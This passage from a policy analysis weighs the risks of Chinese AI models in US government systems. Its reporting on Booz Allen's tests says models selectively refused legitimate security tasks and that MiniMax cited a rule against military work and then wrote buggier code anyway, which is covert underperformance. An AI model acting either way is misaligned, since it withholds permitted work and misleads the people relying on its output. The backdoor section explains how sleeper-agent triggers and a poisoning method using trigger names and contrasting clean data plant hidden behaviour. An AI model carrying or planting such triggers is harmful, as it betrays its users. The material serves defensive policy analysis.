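American models also write insecure code, though nobody has shown that they do so for political reasons. *The Language of Security* cites research in which nearly 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant, contained security weaknesses. An agency has to review code from any model before using it.

### Censored and slanted answers

Foreign origin is the clearest cause of censored answers. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

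CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found that the model's political bias depended heavily on the language of the prompt. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and its answers in Spanish and Arabic contained very little censorship. An agency that tested the model only in English would miss most of the bias.

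This hardly matters for many agencies, because a model that sorts benefit claims or summarises road surveys will seldom need to discuss Taiwan. It matters much more to an asylum officer who asks a model how China treats Falun Gong members, or to an intelligence analyst who uses one to summarise Chinese newspapers. Unfortunately, analysts who work with Chinese texts have the most reason to write prompts in Chinese.

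Refusals can be a nuisance in security work. Booz Allen gave models pairs of similar tasks, one concerning China and the other Russia, such as building a tool to detect a particular state's hackers. It reports that the Chinese models selectively refused the tasks about China, and that MiniMax M2.5 consistently refused to check code for a US weapons system. (The appendix says that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", but this can't be squared with its own chart, in which DeepSeek refused 8% of tasks.)

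A slanted answer is more dangerous than a refusal. Users can see a refusal and try another model, but they may not notice that an answer has left something out. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax's written reasoning cited a rule against helping with military work. The model then wrote the code anyway, with more bugs than usual. Someone who saw only the finished program wouldn't have known about the rule.

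Some of the censorship may come from the developer's service rather than the model's weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models 100 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers through DeepSeek's own service differed significantly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on American political topics.

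Self-hosting doesn't remove all of the censorship. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 from its weights, and the model still refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. The Western models CrowdStrike tested almost always did. Sometimes R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning and then declined to write the code.

American models can also have political slants. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, alongside CrowdStrike's findings. American models also refuse some government work. Claude, for example, wouldn't answer questions from researchers at one agency. These models reflect their developers' views, which may annoy a federal agency. The important difference is that a Chinese model has to satisfy the rules of a government that the agency may be trying to investigate.

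### Deliberate backdoors

Researchers have shown that backdoors in AI models are possible. Heim pointed to research in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a condition was met, such as a particular year appearing in the prompt, and then to write insecure code. A developer could plant such a backdoor, as could an employee or intruder with access to the training process.

Someone might also plant a backdoor by slipping bad examples into a developer's training data. One defence is to inspect or test each batch before training on it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show how this defence can fail. They trained small models on "poisoned" examples, which carried an unwanted trait and a trigger, and on harmless examples of the same kind without the trigger.

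In their simplest experiment, the poisoned data was 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words. A model instructed to answer in German wrote these lists in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name, a model trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

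The effect is surprising because adding clean data should dilute the poison. Clarke and colleagues attribute it to the contrast that the clean examples provide. If every example is a number task from Michael, the model can learn the trait without linking it to Michael in particular. If most number tasks come from other people and don't carry the trait, the name becomes the best way to tell the two kinds apart. When the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples, the effect disappeared.

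They got similar results with other traits, including a harmful one. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7% after they added clean data. This effect is much weaker than the German one, and all the language models tested were small, so the study doesn't show how easily someone could plant a serious backdoor in a frontier model.

But it does show why inspection is difficult. A batch of data can look harmless, have no effect in a trial run, and still create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with other data. Inspection is even harder for an agency that downloads an open-weight model. Developers usually publish the weights without the training data, so the agency can only test the finished model, and a tester who tried every name except Michael would have found nothing wrong.

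None of the studies discussed here found a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Booz Allen says it didn't see the models insert backdoors into the code they wrote, but a model can have a hidden trigger without doing that. The effect CrowdStrike reported, if real, would amount to a weak backdoor, though probably an accidental one. Heim thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted the triggers Booz Allen studied.

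The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because a well-designed backdoor would be very hard to find. Its trigger could be a date, a phrase or the name of an agency in a file, and it could stay unused for years.

The technique is not specific to Chinese models. Clarke and colleagues produced the German backdoor in both Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and a disloyal employee could plant one at an American company. Foreign origin matters because China's security services would have an obvious interest in a backdoor in American government software, and a Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse them. Open weights help defenders a little, since anyone can examine the model and test it as often as they like, whereas customers of a closed model have to trust its developer.

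### What testing, isolation and fine-tuning can remove

An agency that wants to run a Chinese model safely has three main options. It can test the model before using it, isolate it from the internet and other systems, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the agency's own examples. None of these deals with every risk:

| Risk | Testing | Isolation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Finds weaknesses to known attacks, but attackers can invent new ones | Limits the damage a hijacked agent can do | May improve resistance, but needs testing again |
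| Insecure code | Finds many flaws in the code, but not all | Little help once the code is in use elsewhere | May improve the code in general |
| Censored or slanted answers | Finds refusals easily and omissions with difficulty | No help | Can remove refusals; subtle slants are harder |
| Deliberate backdoor | Works only if a test happens to include the trigger | Can stop the model from sending data out, but not from giving bad answers | Uncertain |

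Testing is most useful when it resembles the agency's real work. A model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times and warns that a buyer who runs each test once learns very little. The agency also has to test the exact model it plans to run. CrowdStrike's findings concern a model from January 2025, so an agency can't learn much from them about DeepSeek V4 Pro.

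Checking the code after a model writes it helps too, but *Hidden in the Comments* found that screening missed a substantial share of the vulnerable programs. Booz Allen reports that standard security scanners also missed many of the flaws in its tests.

Isolating an agent is the strongest protection against losing data, but it also makes the agent less useful. An agent that can't read incoming email, for example, can't sort it. A compromise is to give the agent as few permissions as possible, such as letting it read and label messages but not send them or see passwords. Then even a successful hijacking can't do much harm. American models also need this protection, and it works equally well for them.

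Fine-tuning can have unwanted effects. CAISI notes that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals. An agency could use similar methods on a model that won't discuss Falun Gong, but this might also make the model help with dangerous requests.

Assuming that training on clean data will remove a backdoor would be particularly risky. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data made the backdoor stronger. However, they mixed clean and poisoned examples in the same training run, so they didn't test what happens when an agency fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor.

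## How far the restriction should reach

The federal exclusion orders name only one Chinese AI developer, DeepSeek. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino (R-NY), chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar (R-MI), chairman of the select committee on China, proposed keeping every Chinese developer's models out of federal systems. Their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, is mostly about why private companies choose Chinese models and what could happen if they come to depend on them.

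### What the committees learned from three companies

The committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April and to DoorDash in July. They requested documents, took briefings from all three companies, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. They also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. The report calls the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees chose companies they already believed were using Chinese models, so the cases show how companies use these models but not how many do.

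- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb says its AI activity still runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.
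- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but it has set no timetable, as Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, points out.
- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which it defines as costing at least $5,000 to run. Replacing a model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch most other uses almost immediately.

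The report did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information, according to Yeni Şafak.

The report's findings also undercut one of the investigation's claims. When the inquiry began, Moolenaar said Chinese AI companies "could turn over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere" to the Chinese government, as quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. But according to the report, Airbnb's Qwen models run on American infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The report acknowledges that a company can download weights without any relationship with the developer, which the committees present as a problem because it makes use hard to track. Running downloaded weights on American infrastructure also means that Alibaba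 has no Airbnb conversations to hand over, unless it gets them some other way.

### What the chairmen want to ban

The report makes 12 recommendations. Four of them bear directly on exclusion:

- **Agencies:** Chinese-developed models would be barred from federal information systems, with a narrow waiver process.
- **Contractors:** companies couldn't use these models to perform federal contracts.
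- **Critical infrastructure:** operators would have to keep them out of high-risk functions, and couldn't spend federal cybersecurity grants on them.
- **AI bill of materials:** a list would identify the models and other AI components inside a product, and a common standard would show where each model came from.

Airbnb could therefore keep using Qwen to help holidaymakers. A water company could probably use it to answer questions about bills, but not to control pumps. A federal agency couldn't use it for either job without a waiver. So the proposed infrastructure restriction depends on both a model's origin and its use, while the federal one depends almost entirely on origin. In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen favoured "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The infrastructure restriction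 fits that description better than the federal one.

### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

The chairmen worry more about economic dependence. Chinese developers give their weights away or sell access very cheaply, and American companies build products on their models. American developers of open-weight models then lose customers who might have paid for better ones. Once switching is hard, the Chinese developers can raise their prices, or Beijing can cut off access.

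There is good evidence that Chinese models have spread. They made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over a year, according to Bot Mutiny. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts the Chinese share of global AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025.

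The most striking figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. OODA Loop reports that Chinese models account for nearly 60% of American companies' use there. Uren gives 60% as the August share for all open-weight models, "most of them Chinese", which would put the Chinese share between 30% and 60%. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to compare providers, and its data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI. But the data also leaves out anyone who runs Qwen on their own servers, so the committees warn that it could drastically understate how common Chinese models are.

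Some evidence suggests that Beijing wants dependence too. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the business model as giving the weights away and selling the products around them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

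The chairmen compare this with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress set up a programme in 2020 to pay for its removal and provided $1.9 billion, which covered only about 40% of the carriers' approved costs. Congress added roughly $3 billion in December 2024, 12 years after the warning. In August 2026 FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to expand funding for replacing Chinese components, and suggested letting the Federal Communications Commission borrow against future auctions of radio spectrum.

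The comparison fits how a cheap product spreads while the government hesitates. Mark Montgomery of FDD told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always" ignore security to save money up front. The comparison fits removal less well. The report warns that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, but DoorDash's worst case is six months. A carrier has to send crews up towers, whereas a software company has to connect a different model and test the result. Software companies will probably switch models every year or so anyway, because better ones keep coming out.

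Huawei's customers also needed spare parts and updates from Huawei, but downloaded weights keep working even if the developer disappears. If Beijing blocked exports of new models, Airbnb could keep using its current Qwen models and would lose only the chance to upgrade. That loss would matter more as the old models fell behind, but Beijing would still have much less power over Airbnb than a supplier has over a phone network.

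Models are harder to find than radios. A carrier knows which of its towers have Huawei equipment, but a company may not know that a product it bought contains Kimi. Each replacement is fairly quick, but removal across the economy could take years if nobody can find all the copies.

The dependence argument also supports a federal ban only indirectly, because private companies account for most of the adoption the committees describe and could continue as before. The ban would help mainly by reserving federal business for American models, a step the report recommends as part of a national open-weight initiative. The initiative would also give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to frontier models for training.

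### How specific the security risks are

In *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (the Lawfare original of *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*), Uren (2026) agrees with the chairmen about dependence and strongly supports the national initiative. But Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks and thinks organisations should allow for hidden flaws in any AI system.

DoorDash seems to be doing so. It treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and accepts only secure file formats. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which show whether anyone has changed a file since it was published. The hashes wouldn't detect a backdoor the developer added before publishing, but treating every output as untrusted would limit what the backdoor could do.

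Uren's criticism is fair for much of the report, though the committees do name some specific risks. They cite the research on models writing insecure code after politically sensitive prompts, where the evidence is mixed. They also cite an assessment that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. This is alarming, but it mostly helps attackers, and federal purchasing rules don't apply to them.

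The report's own example from South Korea has the same limitation. In late September and early October, someone breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have stopped this. (The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, which the public can't assess.)

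### Three possible rules

A government can restrict models by country of origin, by named supplier, or by a combination of test results and intended use. The No Adversarial AI Act, the China FIREWALL Act and the chairmen's proposal would all use country of origin. The DeepSeek orders name a supplier. No federal rule yet restricts Chinese models by a combination of test results and intended use.

The next table applies the rules to three products a civilian agency might want. None comes from DeepSeek, so the column for a ban by named supplier shows what the current civilian order permits. Other rules might still exclude some of these products.

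| Product | Ban by country of origin | Ban by named supplier | Allow by tested risk and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's hosted Kimi chatbot | Banned | Allowed | Banned for non-public information |
| Alibaba's Qwen, self-hosted on an isolated network | Banned without a waiver | Allowed | Allowed for low-risk tasks if it passes tests |
| American coding tool that runs on Kimi weights | Banned if the rule covers products with Chinese models inside | Allowed | Depends on tests of the finished tool and what it can access |

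The ban by named supplier works worst for the hosted chatbot. An official who pastes a draft contract into Kimi sends it to a company subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek, and the civilian order doesn't prevent this. If the product came from DeepSeek instead, the order would ban all three versions, including an isolated copy that can't send data anywhere.

The main drawback of a ban by country is that it treats a self-hosted Qwen model that summarises road surveys on a disconnected computer the same as an app that sends prompts to China. Chinese models also differed widely in tests of hijacking resistance and code security, so the results don't support treating them as a single group. Nor would a ban by country cover equally insecure models from elsewhere.

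The American coding tool is the hardest case to write a rule for. According to MeriTalk, the China FIREWALL Act, which Josh Gottheimer introduced on October 1 with New York Republican Nick LaLota, would stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models. The ban would presumably cover Composer 2. Under the third rule, an agency would look at the finished tool, including any problems the American company had fixed or added. It would make more sense to approve the tool for suggesting code that a programmer reviews than for changing a live payment system by itself.

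Testing has its own drawbacks. Each new version of a model needs new tests, someone has to decide what counts as passing, and agencies would have to avoid gradually moving an approved model to riskier work. A ban by country requires no testing, and most officials can understand it quickly. It still has difficult cases, such as a company that moves from Beijing to Singapore but keeps its engineers in China.

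Just Security argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and proposes testing them to build up evidence. The best objection is that tests can easily miss a backdoor. Nobody has publicly confirmed one in a released Chinese model, but for software that controls a missile defence radar, even a small chance of a backdoor is a good reason to reject the model. For the road surveys, a backdoor might produce a few bad summaries. How much a model's origin matters should therefore depend on how the agency plans to use the model, as the chairmen already accept for power grids and water systems.

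### Price

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a customer uses them through the developer's interface. Suppose an agency summarises 250,000 documents a day at 2,000 tokens each. If a Chinese model cost 30 cents per million tokens, the agency would pay about $55,000 a year, compared with about $1.6 million for an American model at 30 times the price.

This overstates what a ban would cost, because the agency could choose a cheaper American model. It also shouldn't be sending documents to a Chinese developer's servers. Comparing self-hosted models would be more relevant, but the report doesn't estimate the cost of self-hosting. The weights are usually free, so most of the cost is computing, and an American open-weight model of similar size should cost about the same to run. If the best American open-weight models are still worse than the best Chinese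 ones, the agency would mainly lose quality.

### Access for defenders and researchers

Garbarino called it "highly alarming" that a Chinese open-weight model could reportedly match leading American ones at some cybersecurity tasks, according to Slashdot. The same ability makes such a model useful to defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July because the safeguards on American models blocked its analysis of the attack. Under the chairmen's proposal, a security company doing that work on a federal contract would have had to find another model or get a waiver, probably within hours.

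The chairmen know about this problem, as their inquiry also examined whether the United States leaves defenders to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. Programmes that give vetted defenders less restricted American models would make a ban less harmful to defenders, if they admitted small contractors as well as large agencies. An emergency waiver would also help, but only if an official could grant it at the weekend.

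The restriction needs a clearer exception for research. The chairmen want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and CAISI does this by running downloaded weights on its own servers. A ban on Chinese models in federal information systems would prohibit this testing unless it made an exception. The No Adversarial AI Act would allow research and testing. Approving each test through a narrow waiver process would be slow, and CAISI's results are most useful in the first days after a model's release.

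### Tracing a model's ancestry

A ban that covers American products that contain Chinese models works only if agencies can identify those products. Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for Composer 2, but the House committees say this became public only after an independent developer identified the model. Independent developers might never examine a less prominent product.

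An AI bill of materials would make vendors responsible for identifying the models in their products. One analyst quoted on longform.social says the list must include the base model's origin, the history of later versions, the datasets used, and where the model runs. It would also need constant updates. DoorDash alone uses 25 Chinese model families, not counting any below its $5,000 threshold, and some of its suppliers presumably use others. The list would be useful under any rule the government chose, because an agency can't test or isolate a model it doesn't know it has.

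The list still depends on vendors being honest and well informed. If a subcontractor renames a model and doesn't mention it, the main contractor's list will be wrong. Ancestry can also be ambiguous. An American company might train a new model from scratch, using a few thousand answers from Qwen among millions of other examples. It would be hard to justify calling the result Chinese-developed, but training on enough answers might pass on some of Qwen's behavior. A workable law would need to set a threshold for such data, or ignore training data and cover only models that start from Chinese weights.

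The Trump administration has considered a simpler disclosure requirement for private companies. According to Hindustan Times, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. This would discourage some companies from using Chinese AI without banning it. But it wouldn't tell customers whether a company sends their data to China, which matters more than whether it uses a Chinese model.

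### First Amendment limits outside government

The government has wide freedom to choose its own software but less freedom to restrict what private citizens publish, read or run, because the First Amendment protects speech and the right to receive information from abroad.

Two TikTok rulings from late 2023 show the difference between banning an app on government devices and banning it for everyone. A federal judge in Texas upheld the state's ban on the app on government devices, even though it kept professors at public universities from using those devices to study TikTok. In Montana, another federal judge blocked a law that would have banned the app for everyone in the state.

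In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The court relied on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users. The same reasoning might support a national ban on DeepSeek's app, but it would be much harder to apply to weights that someone runs on a laptop, since those send nothing to China.

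Whether weights count as speech at all is less clear. Some appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so a court might see them as more like a machine than like speech. But a ban would also stop researchers from publishing modified versions and explaining how they work, which looks more like speech. A disclosure rule would be easier to defend, since courts generally allow the government to require plain factual statements about a product.

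A general ban would also be harder to enforce. A federal agency can search its own servers, but a general ban would require finding files that people have already downloaded, copied and renamed. Industry groups would oppose it too. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) warned that "premature restrictions on open models" could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

### Taiwan, Australia and South Korea

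Other governments restricted DeepSeek well before the American order, mostly within weeks of its app becoming popular in January 2025.

Taiwan's restriction reached furthest. On January 31, 2025, its digital ministry told government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because their data could leak across the border. The House chairmen also want to restrict the use of AI in critical infrastructure, but their restriction would cover all Chinese models and apply only to high-risk functions.

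Australia followed on February 4 with an order to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government systems and devices. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the government judged products by their risk, not their country. But the order took the form of a ban on a named supplier, much like the later American one. Private citizens could still use the app.

South Korea began with decisions by individual ministries. In early February 2025 the defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers with internet access. The country's privacy regulator dealt separately with the public's use of the app. DeepSeek regained access to South Korea's app stores by changing its practices, but such changes would not lift a ban based on country of origin.
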